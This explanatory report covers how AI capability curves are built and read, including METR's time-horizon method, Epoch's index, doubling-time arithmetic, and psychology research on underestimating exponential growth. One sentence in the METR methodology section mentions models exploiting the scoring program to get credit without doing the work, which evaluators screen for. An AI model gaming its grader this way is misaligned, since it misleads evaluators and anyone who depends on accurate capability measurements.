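# How decision-makers and forecasters read AI capability growth curves

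## What an AI capability curve plots and how to read one

An AI capability curve plots a measure of what AI systems can do against their release dates. Each dot stands for one model. Most charts focus on frontier models, which were among the most capable when they were released, and a line through the dots shows the trend. Readers often extrapolate by extending that line past the last dot. People who have to plan care about these charts because they want to know what AI will be able to do next year, and the curve is one of the few things they have to go on.

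The time axis is easy to read, but the vertical axis is hard to interpret because capability, unlike weight or temperature, has no natural unit. Three measures are common: the percentage of a test that a model gets right, an index that pools many tests, and the length of the tasks that a model can complete. Two models can be close together on one measure and far apart on another.

### Percentages, an index and task length

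A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with an agreed way of marking the answers. The simplest capability curve plots the percentage score, which cannot pass 100% and in practice stops lower. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, tracks scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test on subjects from history to law. Guessing scores 25%. OpenAI's GPT-2 scored 32.4%, and GPT-3, the best model when the test came out in 2020, scored 43.9%. GPT-4 reached 86.4%, GPT-4o 88.7% in 2024 and GPT-4.1 90.2% in 2025. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so a model that answers correctly cannot score much above 93%, and Lee points out that the differences among recent models may be noise.

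Benchmark scores plotted over time climb steeply and then flatten. They flatten because models solve nearly everything in the test, so it can no longer distinguish between them. Researchers call this benchmark saturation. The same problem occurs at the bottom of the range, where a weak model and a much weaker one both score zero on a very hard test.

Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects data on AI, built the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) to get round this. The index combines scores from 41 benchmarks into one number per model. The trick is overlap. If one model has taken tests A and B, and another has taken B and C, their results on B tie all three tests to a common scale. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, set out the method, which borrows from the statistics of school exams. The expected score of a model on a benchmark is

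score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and a is a slope particular to that benchmark. When C equals D, the model should get 50%. Epoch estimates all the Cs, Ds and slopes together from the scores alone, without using release dates or computing power.

The same gain on the index can look like steady progress or a leap, depending on the slope of the benchmark plotted. In an example from Epoch AI, the benchmarks WeirdML and ARC-AGI have the same difficulty, 145.4, but WeirdML has a shallow slope and ARC-AGI a steep one. A model that moves from 140 to 150 on the index should go from 39% to 59% on WeirdML, and from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI.

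The units of the index are a convention. Epoch fixes Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 at 150, and scores other models relative to those two, so it makes no sense to call GPT-5 "15% more capable" because its score is 15% higher. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that the single number also hides specialisation. Claude models did better on a coding benchmark than their overall capability predicted, and worse on one that involves images.

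The third axis is the time horizon, which METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, uses for its well-known chart. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. This is the easiest of the three axes to picture, because it is in minutes or hours, but it takes the most explaining.

### How METR calculates a time horizon

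Kwa and colleagues (2025) proposed the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*. It starts with a collection of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The tasks in the first version took humans between one second and 16 hours, according to METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025). Each task is self-contained, and a program can check whether the result is right. One of the longer tasks, speeding up a tool that tests trading strategies, takes a human programmer about eight hours.

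METR then pays people to do the tasks. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the METR page that carries the chart, describes them as skilled professionals with about five years of relevant experience on average. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the AI and work as fast as they can. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts, so attempts of one hour and four hours make a two-hour task. Where METR has no reliable timings, it uses expert estimates or times from quality checks. The professionals start without prior knowledge of the task's context, like a new hire. Somebody who already knew the code would often be quicker, so METR says its task lengths are probably too long.

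METR then connects each model to a scaffold, which is software that gives the model tools and manages its steps. It runs the model six independent times on every task, for roughly a thousand runs in all. Reviewers look for runs in which the model exploited the scoring program to get credit without doing the work.

The result is a list of successes and failures on tasks of known length. Success becomes less likely as tasks get longer, and METR describes the decline with a logistic curve fitted to the logarithm of task length. One way to write it is

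P(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where t is the human time for the task, P(t) is the model's chance of success, and b sets how sharply success falls off. The number h is the 50% time horizon: put t = h into the formula and the answer is one half, whatever b may be. The 80% horizon is the t at which P(t) is 0.8, which works out at h × (1/4)^(1/b). If b were 1, a model with a 50% horizon of four hours would have an 80% horizon of one hour. This is why two people can quote very different horizons for the same model and both be right.

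A 50% success rate is an average across tasks, and a model's chance of success can vary widely from one task to another. METR reports that GPT-5, which has a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes, always succeeded at around a third of tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The horizon also doesn't measure how long the AI works, since AI systems are usually several times faster than people on tasks they complete.

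The last step produces the trend. METR plots the logarithm of each frontier model's horizon against its release date and fits a straight line:

log₂ h = c + T/d

Here T is the release date, c is a constant, and d is the horizon's doubling time. A steeper line means a shorter d. Kwa and colleagues found a doubling time of about seven months since 2019, with signs of a faster pace since 2024. Readers need to know which period a doubling time covers. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives four months as the original plot's finding, but METR had offered that figure only as a possible pace for 2024.

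### Doubling times and the two ways of drawing them

With a doubling time of d months, a quantity grows in a year by a factor of

2^(12/d)

If d is in days, the exponent is 365/d. Two measurements taken some months apart are enough to calculate d. The base-2 logarithm of the later measurement divided by the earlier one is the number of doublings, and the number of months divided by the number of doublings is d in months.

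| Doubling time | Growth in one year | Growth in three years |
|---|---|---|
| 3.6 months | about 10 times | about 1,000 times |
| 7 months | about 3.3 times | about 35 times |
| 12 months | 2 times | 8 times |

The gap between seven months and 3.6 months sounds modest. After three years it is the difference between 35 and 1,000.

The same numbers can look gradual or explosive depending on how someone plots them. Lee lists rounded 50% horizons for five models, from GPT-3.5, which powered the original ChatGPT, to Claude Opus 4.6 of February 2026. Suppose one person plots them on a linear axis, with one centimetre per hour, and another uses a logarithmic axis, where equal distances represent equal ratios, with one centimetre for each doubling above 30 seconds.

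| Model | Horizon | Height, linear axis | Height, logarithmic axis |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 30 seconds | 0.01 cm | 0 cm |
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 4 minutes | 0.07 cm | 3.0 cm |
| o1 (December 2024) | 40 minutes | 0.7 cm | 6.3 cm |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 3 hours | 3 cm | 8.5 cm |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 12 hours | 12 cm | 10.5 cm |

On the linear axis, the curve looks flat for years and then rises steeply. The step from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, an eightfold gain, is thinner than a pencil line. On the logarithmic axis, the dots climb at a nearly steady rate, and the nine hours between GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.6 take up less room than the three and a half minutes between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Both plots are accurate, but distance on the linear axis shows how many hours were added, while distance on the logarithmic axis shows the factor of growth. Which plot people read better is a question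 for experiments.

An ECI chart has an ordinary linear axis and shows roughly a straight line. Ho and colleagues found that their capability scores track the *logarithm* of METR's horizons fairly well (R² = 0.85, where 1 would be a perfect fit), so adding a fixed number of points corresponds to multiplying task length by a roughly fixed factor. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) gives a rule of thumb of about five ECI points per doubling of the 80% horizon. A straight line on an ECI chart therefore corresponds to roughly exponential growth in task length and does not imply slower progress than METR's chart shows.

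### Shapes of growth

Three shapes often come up in arguments over these charts. In each formula, H is the quantity on the vertical axis and t is time.

Exponential growth has a constant doubling time, d. The value at time t is H(t) = H₀ × 2^(t/d), where H₀ is the starting value, and its graph is a straight line on a logarithmic axis.

Logistic growth follows an S-curve with a ceiling K: H(t) = K / (1 + e^(−r(t − t₀))). The constant r sets the speed. The curve starts out almost exponentially, reaches half of K at its inflection point, t₀, and then levels off. METR's success curve and Epoch's index use the same mathematical form to describe how one model performs on harder or easier tasks, with a ceiling of 100%, whereas a logistic trend over time is a claim that AI progress will eventually level off.

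In superexponential growth, the doubling time gets shorter, so the line bends upward even on a logarithmic axis. One simple version is the hyperbola H(t) = A / (T − t), where A is a constant and T is a fixed date. If T is four years away, the next three doublings take two years, one year and six months, and the formula reaches infinity at T, which nobody takes literally. Milder versions, in which each doubling takes, say, 10% less time than the one before, also reach infinity at a fixed date, but only if the pattern continues forever.

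These shapes are hard to tell apart from early data. If an exponential is matched to the start of a logistic curve, the logistic falls below it by a percentage equal to the share of the ceiling it has reached. At 5% of its ceiling, the logistic is 5% below the exponential, which is far less than the measurement error on any recent model. METR fits an exponential because it described the data up to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola did, and because METR had seen no slowing from which to estimate a ceiling. Other analysts dispute that choice.

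### Who reads the curves, and where they stand

METR had about 30 staff when The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?* described its time-horizon chart as an obsession among AI researchers, Wall Street investors and industry watchers. The article ties the chart to companies' spending of hundreds of billions of dollars on data centres and chips. It is safer to say that the chart and the spending support the same story than that one caused the other. Still, investors who expect the trend to continue have a reason to pay for the next data centre.

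Officials mostly see capability curves in summaries. *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, by Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, presented an update to the International AI Safety Report, a document for policymakers backed by 30 countries. It reported that leading scores on Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test written by experts, rose from about 5% to about 25% during 2025, and that the 50% time horizon grew from about 40 minutes to over two hours between January and August. The first is a fivefold rise in a test score and the second a threefold rise in a length of time, so the two can't be compared directly. Governments still use such figures to decide when developers should have to report on their systems, and developers use them to decide how many people they need to review work that AI has done.

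Forecasters extend the curve to predict future capabilities. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) describes how she did this in January 2026. The longest measured time horizon was about five hours, and horizons had been doubling a little less than twice a year. Extending that trend gave somewhat under 20 hours by the end of 2026, and she raised her median guess to 24 hours because the recent pace might have been faster. Within weeks, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours, and she judged her forecast far too low.

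At the end of 2026 the METR curve is somewhere above ten hours at 50% success, and it is hard to be more exact. In May METR added Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, and warned the same day that its task suite could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. Naam reads that model's 80% horizon as four hours. In November METR introduced longer and more open-ended tasks, and Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, still described fast improvement and growing difficulty in measuring it. METR also warns that its chart is not a complete list of the best models, since METR skips some and takes weeks or more to evaluate others.

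Ho and colleagues estimate that the frontier advances by 0.55 units a year on the original scale of Epoch's index, the ECI, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.45 to 0.67. This converts to roughly 13 to 16 points a year on today's ECI, based on the two models that anchor it. GPT-5, released in August 2025, scores 150, so if the frontier kept to this pace, it would reach around 170 by the end of 2026.

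### What a reader has to judge

Anyone who draws a conclusion from one of these charts has made five judgements, usually without noticing. It helps to consider them separately, because a person can be right about one and badly wrong about another.

1. What does the vertical axis measure? In August 2026 Elon Musk posted a chart of rising blue bars, dated July 2023 to July 2026, to show that AI was a "supersonic tsunami". It had no vertical axis, and Novak (2026), in *No One Knows What the Hell Elon Musk's AI Graph Means*, could not tell whether the bars stood for spending, data centres or test scores. Labelled axes leave a subtler problem. Lewis (2026), in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, argues that no available measure has equal units, in the sense that one more point always means the same amount of "better". If he is right, statements such as "this model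 was a big leap" hold for the measure and may not hold for capability itself.

2. How fast did it grow? The answer depends on where the line begins. From GPT-4 to Claude Opus 4.6, Lee's figures give a doubling time of 4.7 months. Starting from o1 gives 3.4 months. The yearly factors are about 6 and about 12, from the same chart.

3. How certain is that? METR's confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6, the range of values compatible with its data, ran from 5 to 66 hours. With the lower figure, the doubling time since GPT-4 comes out at 5.6 months, and with the higher at 3.5. (METR's own line uses many models, so one dot moves it less.) The slope is on firmer ground than the level. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reworked the analysis to allow for uncertainty in the human timings and found that doubling times moved by less than 10% in every variation,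 while a systematic timing error could shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 either way. There is a simple reason for the contrast. Multiplying every horizon by the same number slides the whole line up or down a logarithmic axis and leaves its slope alone. The slope would change if the error grew with task length, for instance because METR had hired stronger people for the harder tasks, and ErnestScribbler did not have the data to rule that out.

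4. Will it go on? A fitted line carries no information about causes. Ho and colleagues call their own extrapolation naive for this reason, as it leaves out whatever drives the trend and might slow it. Epoch AI found that progress had sped up on three measures, which lean heavily on programming and mathematics. Answers there are easy to check automatically, and this suits reinforcement learning, a way of training models by rewarding correct results. Whether the faster pace lasts, and whether it spreads to other kinds of work, depends on how far that method reaches.

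5. What does it mean outside the test? METR's tasks are cleaner than most jobs, and METR expects horizons across all economically valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude. Naam compared the benchmark with figures that OpenAI and Google published on AI use in their own research. He puts the length of task at which models succeed 80% of the time at around nine minutes inside Google and 16 minutes inside OpenAI, against estimates of several hours from the METR scale. The OpenAI figure includes his own adjustment for ambiguous requests and faulty tools. Part of the gap also comes from the choice of human, since an expert in a particular field may finish a task up to ten times faster than the generally skilled people whom METR timed. But Naam's gaps are 33-fold and 41-fold, so even the full tenfold allowance would leave a factor of three or four to explain.

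## Laboratory experiments on extending growth curves

Since the 1970s, psychologists have shown people the beginning of a growing series and asked them to continue it. When the series grows by a constant percentage, most people guess too low, often by a factor of ten or more. Researchers call this exponential growth bias. Separate research on forecasting from ordinary charts has found a milder habit, trend damping, in which people extend an upward trend less steeply than the data rise. Either habit would lead a reader of AI charts to expect too little progress. But experimenters can score the answers in a laboratory because they chose the formula behind the series, while nobody knows how AI progress will continue.

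### The first experiments

Wagenaar and Sagaria started this literature in 1975 with *Misperception of exponential growth*. They gave participants five yearly values, such as 3, 7, 20, 55 and 148, and asked for the value five years later. Each number is about 2.7 times the one before, and continuing this growth for five more years gives 22,026. Ninety per cent of participants gave less than half the value the researchers counted as correct.

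A short formula describes the answers. If a series really multiplies by g each year, people respond as though it multiplied by

m × g^β

where β is the share of the exponent that they take into account and m is a general readiness to name large numbers. Somebody who extends the series perfectly has m = 1 and β = 1. Timmers and Wagenaar, in *Inverse statistics and misperception of exponential growth*, a follow-up from 1977, put β for most of the 1975 participants at about 0.20 when they saw a table of numbers and only 0.04 when they saw a graph.

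With shares this small and m at 1, a person who sees the numbers multiplies by 1.22 a year instead of 2.72 and arrives at about 400. A person who sees the graph multiplies by 1.04 and arrives at about 180. Both answers are lower than the 613 given by a straight line through the last two points. In practice m was often slightly above 1, which raises the answers somewhat, but they stay far below 22,026.

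People extrapolated exponential growth less accurately when they saw more data points from the same period. *Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data* (Wagenaar and Timmers, 1978) describes an experiment with 128 psychology students in Leiden. The students saw the same stretch of growth, for instance from 3 to 148, as three, five or seven numbers. They then had 20 seconds to estimate the value after the same number of years again if the process continued uninhibited. The series multiplied by between 2.7 and 5 at each of the original five steps.

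If the slowest of these series keeps growing exponentially, it reaches about 8,100. The formula that Wagenaar and Timmers fitted to the answers puts the typical response near 780 for students who saw three numbers, 440 for those who saw five and 320 for those who saw seven. β was close to zero throughout, meaning that people multiplied the last number by about the same amount whether the series was growing quickly or slowly. The students who saw three numbers did better only because they were more willing to give large answers. Wagenaar and Timmers think that people judge growth from the differences between neighbouring values, which shrink when more values cover the same stretch of the curve. They had seen the same effect with displays that used no numbers, including in experiments published in 1979 on duckweed spreading over a pond. If the effect carries over to AI, a chart with a dot for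 every release may seem to show slower growth than a chart of the same trend with a dot for every second year.

Falling series are much easier to extend than rising ones. Timmers and Wagenaar gave students in Utrecht 21 series that shrank by a constant percentage. The median student took account of 54% to 65% of the exponent, and the best quarter gave the right answers. A second group named the year in which the series would reach a certain level. The right answer was always 1980, and even students towards the weaker end of the group said 1980 or 1982. With graphs, the shape of the curve mattered more than its direction. Another 27 students compared rising curves with falling ones. In each pair, one curve started slowly and steepened, while the other started steeply and flattened out. The flattening curve was the rising one in half of the graphs. In 67% of the comparisons, the students expected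 the flattening curve to reach the edge of the picture first.

A falling series can't go below zero, so extreme answers are harder to give, and most of the change has already happened in the data shown. An AI chart could use this by plotting the cost of a fixed level of performance, or the share of tasks that a model fails. But the quantity would have to fall by a constant percentage, and failure rates often don't.

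### A formula for partial compounding

Economists wanted a version of the bias that they could apply to savings and debt. In 2016 Levy and Tasoff, in *Exponential-Growth Bias and Lifecycle Consumption*, modelled people who partly neglect compounding. When growth is the same in every period, the factor by which such a person expects a quantity to grow is

(1 + αi)^n + (1 − α) × n × i

where i is the growth per period as a fraction, n is the number of periods and α runs from 0 to 1. At α = 1 the second term disappears and ordinary compounding is left. At α = 0 the formula becomes 1 + n × i, a straight line. In between, the person compounds part of the growth and simply adds up the rest.

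If a time horizon of one hour doubles every four months, growth per period is 100%, so i = 1, and two years contain six periods.

| Time from now | Purely linear reader (α = 0) | Half-biased reader (α = 0.5) | Correct compounding (α = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 2 hours | 2 hours | 2 hours |
| 1 year | 4 hours | 4.9 hours | 8 hours |
| 2 years | 7 hours | 14 hours | 64 hours |
| 3 years | 10 hours | 43 hours | 512 hours |

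All three readers agree about the next four months. The linear reader's forecast is too low by a factor of two after a year and by a factor of 51 after three years. A correct short-term forecast is therefore little reason to trust a forecaster's longer-term ones, since someone who completely neglects compounding can still get the short term right.

The result also depends on what the reader treats as a period. If the half-biased reader thinks in years, with eightfold growth in each, the same formula gives 27 hours after two years rather than 14. The same reader can therefore make a larger or smaller error depending on how the growth rate is worded.

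Updating helps too. A half-biased reader who sees the true figure of 8 hours after a year, and forecasts again from there, expects 39 hours a year later, which is well short of the true 64 but much closer than the first attempt. The true figure will still exceed the reader's forecast every year. Levy and Tasoff derive a similar pattern for savers and borrowers, who keep changing their plans because their balances keep growing more than they expected.

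They also measured the bias in a representative US sample, paying participants for accurate answers. About a third of participants scored as fully biased (α = 0). People with a stronger bias had accumulated fewer assets, although this correlation can't establish that the bias made them poorer. A simple graph did not reduce the bias.

Other savings research has found similar results. In the first experiment of *Misunderstanding Savings Growth* (2011), most participants expected savings to grow linearly over 40 years. At 7% interest, a single deposit grows about fifteenfold in that time, compared with less than fourfold if only the original deposit earned interest.

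The two formulas can give very different predictions. If the β of 0.20 from Wagenaar and Sagaria's tables carried over to the one-hour horizon, and m were 1, the reader would expect 2.3 hours after two years, well below the linear reader's 7. Formulas like these are best treated as what Schonger and Sele (2021), in *Intuition and exponential growth*, call as-if models, which are meant to predict what people believe or do without describing how they think. A person's answers may match α = 0.5 even if the person never did the calculation in the formula.

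The bias also affects how people see past growth. *Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing* reports a March 2020 experiment in which participants guessed the number of coronavirus cases on each of the five previous days. Their average guesses lay almost on a straight line. They were too high for the first three days and too low for the last two, and they understated growth over the whole period by 45.7%. Someone who remembers AI progress in the same way would overrate older models and underrate the newest ones, and would then extend a trend that was already too flat.

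### How much weight the 1975 result can bear

Researchers had cited Wagenaar and Sagaria's study at least 320 times by January 2022, and citations rose steeply after the start of the pandemic. Its most quoted result, that 90% of people gave estimates below half the correct value, has a serious flaw. The value of 22,026 is correct only if the series is exponential, and five rounded numbers aren't enough to establish that.

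Other smooth curves go through the same points. The simplest polynomial that passes through 3, 7, 20, 55 and 148 reaches about 4,350 five years later, a fifth of the official answer. A participant who used it to predict 4,350 would have counted as badly biased, even though the curve fits the data exactly.

The cut-off at one half is also strict, because small errors in the yearly multiplier compound over five years. Anyone who uses 2.36 instead of 2.72, an error of 13%, ends up at half of the target. Rounding alone can cause an error this large. The first two numbers, 3 and 7, suggest a multiplier of 2.33, and applying that to the last number gives about 10,200, which is below the cut-off. "Below half" therefore includes both people who ignored the growth and people who compounded sensibly from a slightly low estimate.

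Jones suggested in 1977 that people might fit simple polynomials, and Wagenaar and Timmers designed their 1978 experiment partly to test this. The simplest polynomial through three numbers leads to 737, while the exponential leads to about 8,100. The simplest polynomial through five numbers leads to 2,625, and through seven to 4,035. If people fit polynomials, their forecasts should rise as they see more points, but the forecasts fell. The typical answer after three numbers was close to 780, which is consistent with a polynomial, but the answers after five and seven were not.

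So the 1975 result is still right about the direction of the error, but its 90% figure is a poor measure of how bad people are at this. The savings research doesn't have this problem, because the rules of compound interest determine the correct answer. In *Analyzing the misperception of exponential growth in graphs*, Ciccione, Sablé-Meyer and Dehaene (2022) asked 521 people to extend scatterplots, some by pointing and some by naming a number. Participants extended straight-line trends precisely and with hardly any bias, but they underestimated exponential trends when the data were noisy. Their difficulty was evidently with the curvature rather than with following a trend upward.

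Seeing exponential growth in the news every day does not seem to be enough to stop people from underestimating it. *Anticipating trajectories of exponential growth*, a 2021 paper, reports an experiment conducted during the COVID-19 pandemic in which 122 people judged 20 figures each and still underestimated the growth. The error was largest on linear axes and for epidemics that were already well advanced. An AI curve on a linear axis is also steepest in its later stages.

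### Trend damping and its defence

Most charts that people forecast from at work show sales, prices or demand, which rarely grow as fast as Wagenaar's series. Research on judgemental forecasting, in which people forecast by eye and experience instead of with a statistical model, uses these more ordinary series. In an early study, Eggleton (1982) reported that people continue a trend less steeply than the data show.

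Lawrence and Makridakis (1989), in *Factors affecting judgmental forecasts and confidence intervals*, gave 350 MBA students 18 series that differed in trend, noise and graphical presentation. They compared the students' forecasts and confidence intervals with those from an ordinary regression. The forecasts departed from the regression depending on the trend and presentation but not on the amount of noise, so the students handled noisy data reasonably well when making forecasts. They handled it less well when drawing confidence intervals, because the trend strongly affected the width of the intervals and noise affected it too little.

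That second finding matters for readers of METR's chart, whose interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours. A reader who puts about the same margin around every trend would be far too sure of this one. Forecasters also tend to rely on the last point or two of a series, which can cause errors in either direction here. If the latest model's true horizon is half the measured one, a forecast that starts from the measured value will be twice as high as it should be at every later date, even if the growth rate is right.

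Damping looks like a mistake in experiments where the trend is set to continue, but it may be sensible elsewhere. Harvey and Reimers (2013), in *Trend Damping*, give three possible explanations. People may start from the last data point and adjust too little for the trend. They may shift their forecasts towards the average of the trends they have seen in the same experiment, which would make damping partly a product of the laboratory. Or they may have adapted to a world in which trends usually weaken.

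These explanations have different consequences. Someone who always adjusts too little should underestimate the steepness of every trend, even a gentle one. Someone pulled towards an average should underestimate steep trends and overestimate gentle ones. The third explanation, which psychologists call ecological, also allows for overestimation when a trend is gentler than people have learned to expect. The first habit would therefore lead people to underestimate any AI capability curve, whereas the other two would mostly do so when the curve is unusually steep.

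The ecological explanation has considerable support. Schonger and Sele note that most or perhaps all exponential growth has some limit, so a logistic model may be better for the long run. Epidemics, for example, run out of people to infect. Gardner and McKenzie reported in 1985 that statistical forecasting methods became more accurate when they projected only part of a trend, which is roughly what people do when they flatten trends by eye.

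Damping is a weaker defence of the answers in Wagenaar's experiments. The instructions told people to assume that nothing would stop the process, so a participant who allowed for a slowdown was answering a different question. Damping can also explain only a modest shortfall. The students who saw seven numbers had seen the series grow almost fiftyfold, to 148, yet they predicted that it would only roughly double, to about 320, over the same length of time, which is too sharp a slowdown for any plausible caution about limits to explain.

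A rule that works on average may not work for AI. A forecaster who had damped the trend in METR's time horizons each year since 2019 would have forecast too low each year. The trend may still flatten, and damped forecasts would then be more accurate, but laboratory experiments can't show when that will happen.

Some evidence points to the opposite error. Ciccione (2021) reports that people can judge a noisy scatterplot after seeing it for a tenth of a second. They can tell whether it rises, fit a line to it and extend that line, and they take the noise and the number of points into account. But they make the slope too steep. This is hard to reconcile with trend damping, and with the nearly unbiased linear forecasts that Ciccione and colleagues found a year later. One possible reason for the difference is that fitting a line to dots is a geometric task, whereas forecasting invites people to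 think about how things usually turn out.

Drawing the line too steep could matter a great deal on a logarithmic chart such as METR's. In the earlier example, the one-hour horizon doubled six times in two years, reaching 64 hours. If a reader draws the line 10% too steep, the horizon doubles 6.6 times and reaches 97 hours. If the reader draws it 10% too flat, the horizon reaches 42 hours. With a logarithmic axis, readers don't have to follow a curve, but it is harder to see how much a small error in slope changes the result.

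### Expertise, numeracy and payment

Ciccione and colleagues found that people who knew more mathematics underestimated exponential growth less. However, *Exponential Growth Bias of Infectious Diseases*, the protocol for a systematic review, cites studies that found the bias even in people with an advanced mathematical education. It also cites evidence that many non-experts overrate their ability to estimate exponential growth, so readers' confidence is a poor guide to whether they need a calculator.

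Experience is a more doubtful remedy. According to Timmers and Wagenaar, more experienced participants in the 1975 study mainly had a higher m, meaning they had learned to name bigger numbers without becoming much more sensitive to how fast a particular series grew. Such a person might do well on a fast series and overshoot on a slow one. The same could happen to people who follow AI closely and have learned from repeated surprises to add a bit to every forecast. They would be right more often than before for as long as the surprises continued.

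Financial incentives for accuracy don't remove the bias either. Levy and Tasoff's participants had them, and a third still ignored compounding altogether. Because everyone in the sample had these incentives, the study can't show how much worse people would have done without them. But it does rule out the idea that the bias only reflects careless answers to a questionnaire.

Most of this evidence comes from students and members of the public, and Wagenaar and Timmers gave their students 20 seconds per problem. AI researchers and professional forecasters may do better, particularly since they can use a spreadsheet to calculate compound growth. The bias is more likely to affect people who look at someone else's chart, or hear a growth rate in a briefing, and form an impression of where things will be in three years.

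### When a low forecast is a mistake

A forecast below the target is an error in the laboratory, but with an AI chart it could instead reflect a judgement that progress will slow. Suppose three people see a chart of a one-hour horizon that doubles every four months, and all of them expect it to reach about 14 hours in two years. The first expects the doubling to continue but has neglected half of the compounding. The second expects the doubling time to lengthen to a little over six months. The third expects a logistic curve with a ceiling of about 18 hours.

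Only the first person has made a mistake that anyone can identify today, because their forecast contradicts their own assumption. The other two have calculated correctly and may or may not be right about AI. To tell the first person from the other two, a researcher has to ask for the expected doubling time and the expected horizon separately, then check whether they agree. A researcher who records only the final number can't distinguish bias from scepticism, nor can a critic who sees only a cautious forecast.

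The check also works in the other direction. A person who says growth is bound to slow soon but predicts 64 hours has not allowed for any slowdown.

A forecast can pass the check and still be wrong. Cotra compounded METR's trend correctly in January 2026, but within weeks she judged her forecast far too low. Her error was in the growth rate, so lessons in compounding would not have helped her.

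## Survey experiments about the pace of AI

Most experiments on growth use savings, epidemics or bare numbers, but since 2017 a few researchers have asked people about AI progress. Their surveys show what people expect from AI, and when they give different texts to randomly chosen groups, they can also show what changes those expectations. The surveys seldom show whose expectations are right, because most of the questions were about years that were still in the future.

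The largest set of these studies is Meikle's (2018) doctoral dissertation in business administration, *Unaware or Unaccepting*. Meikle predicted that exponential growth bias would lead people to underrate AI, and that motivated reasoning (judging evidence by whether its conclusion is welcome) would lead them to resist the unpleasant consequences of rapid progress. He recruited Americans for all six studies on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, and paid them 10 to 30 cents each.

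### Late about the past, early about the future

In September 2017, 213 people estimated when computers or robots would be able to do each of 12 tasks. They could also name a past year or answer "never". According to Meikle, machines had already done four of the tasks.

| Task | Year AI did it, according to Meikle | Median answer | Answered "never" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beat a human at matching images | 2015 | 2020 | 10% |
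| Identify types of cancer in patients | 2016 | 2030 | 15% |
| Beat a professional poker player | 2017 | 2020 | 7% |
| Scan legal documents for errors | 2017 | 2020 | 5% |

Four other tasks were matters of opinion, such as writing news articles that readers can't tell from human work. The median answers for these were 2025 or 2030. For writing computer programs comparable to those written by humans, the median was 2030, which now looks late given Claude Opus 4.6's 12-hour horizon. No machine had done the last four tasks. People expected a computer to host a game show by 2030 and organise a fundraiser by 2050, but most thought no computer would ever write a blockbuster screenplay or start a religion.

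Meikle attributes the late dates in the table to exponential growth bias. But his participants saw no curve or earlier results to extend, and they may just have missed the news. The poker program Libratus had beaten four professionals earlier that year, so a person who hadn't heard about it and guessed 2020 was off by three years. Hearing the news would correct that mistake, whereas someone who misreads growth would underestimate the next step too. Meikle didn't ask what people had heard, so his study can't separate the two explanations. A survey by Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) of 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy measured factual knowledge of AI alongside beliefs about its economic effects, although its purpose was to explain why AI has not become a polarising political issue.

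The answer key is also open to dispute. As evidence that AI could identify cancer, Meikle cites a television report on IBM's Watson, which named the same treatments as doctors in 99% of 1,000 cases. But choosing a treatment for a known cancer is a different task from identifying the type of cancer. So the item with the largest gap, 14 years, also has the weakest evidence that AI had done the task.

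Dreyfuss and Raux (2024), in *Human Learning about AI Performance*, suggest that people may give such answers because they judge AI by the features of a task that matter for human performance. This explanation fits only part of the pattern. Diagnosing cancer takes a person years of training, and it received the latest date of the four tasks, but checking legal documents also takes training, and people dated that to 2020.

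Meikle's second study tested his main prediction, that people underestimate AI progress and so would give later dates for AI milestones than experts do. The prediction failed. He gave 388 people questions from two earlier surveys of AI experts. One asked about high-level machine intelligence, defined as AI that can carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human. The other asked when a computer would pass an hour-long Turing test, in which it must hold a typed conversation without the questioner being able to tell it is a machine.

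| Event and probability | Lay median | Expert median |
|---|---|---|
| High-level machine intelligence, 10% | 2021 | 2022 |
| High-level machine intelligence, 50% | 2040 | 2045 |
| High-level machine intelligence, 90% | 2055 | 2075 |
| Turing test, 10% | 2020 | 2020 |
| Turing test, 50% | 2030 | 2040 |
| Turing test, 90% | 2050 | 2075 |

The lay dates were never later than the experts', and at the 90% level they were 20 to 25 years earlier. The comparison is rough. The experts answered between 2009 and 2013 and might have given different dates in 2017. Only 21 of them took the Turing test survey, and Meikle could not run a significance test without access to the experts' individual answers.

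Larger surveys have found the same pattern, though. In *High-level machine intelligence*, a survey of 2,000 US adults by the AI governance research centre GovAI, the median respondent saw a 54% chance of such machines by 2028. GovAI also pooled the forecasts using the method of a 2016 survey of AI researchers. The public's pooled forecast reached a 50% chance in 2026, and the researchers' in 2061. Part of this 35-year gap may come from the wording, because the public was asked about machines that beat the median human and the researchers about machines that beat everybody. GovAI doubts that the wording matters much and cites a pilot survey with similar results, but the pilot also asked only about the intelligence of an average human.

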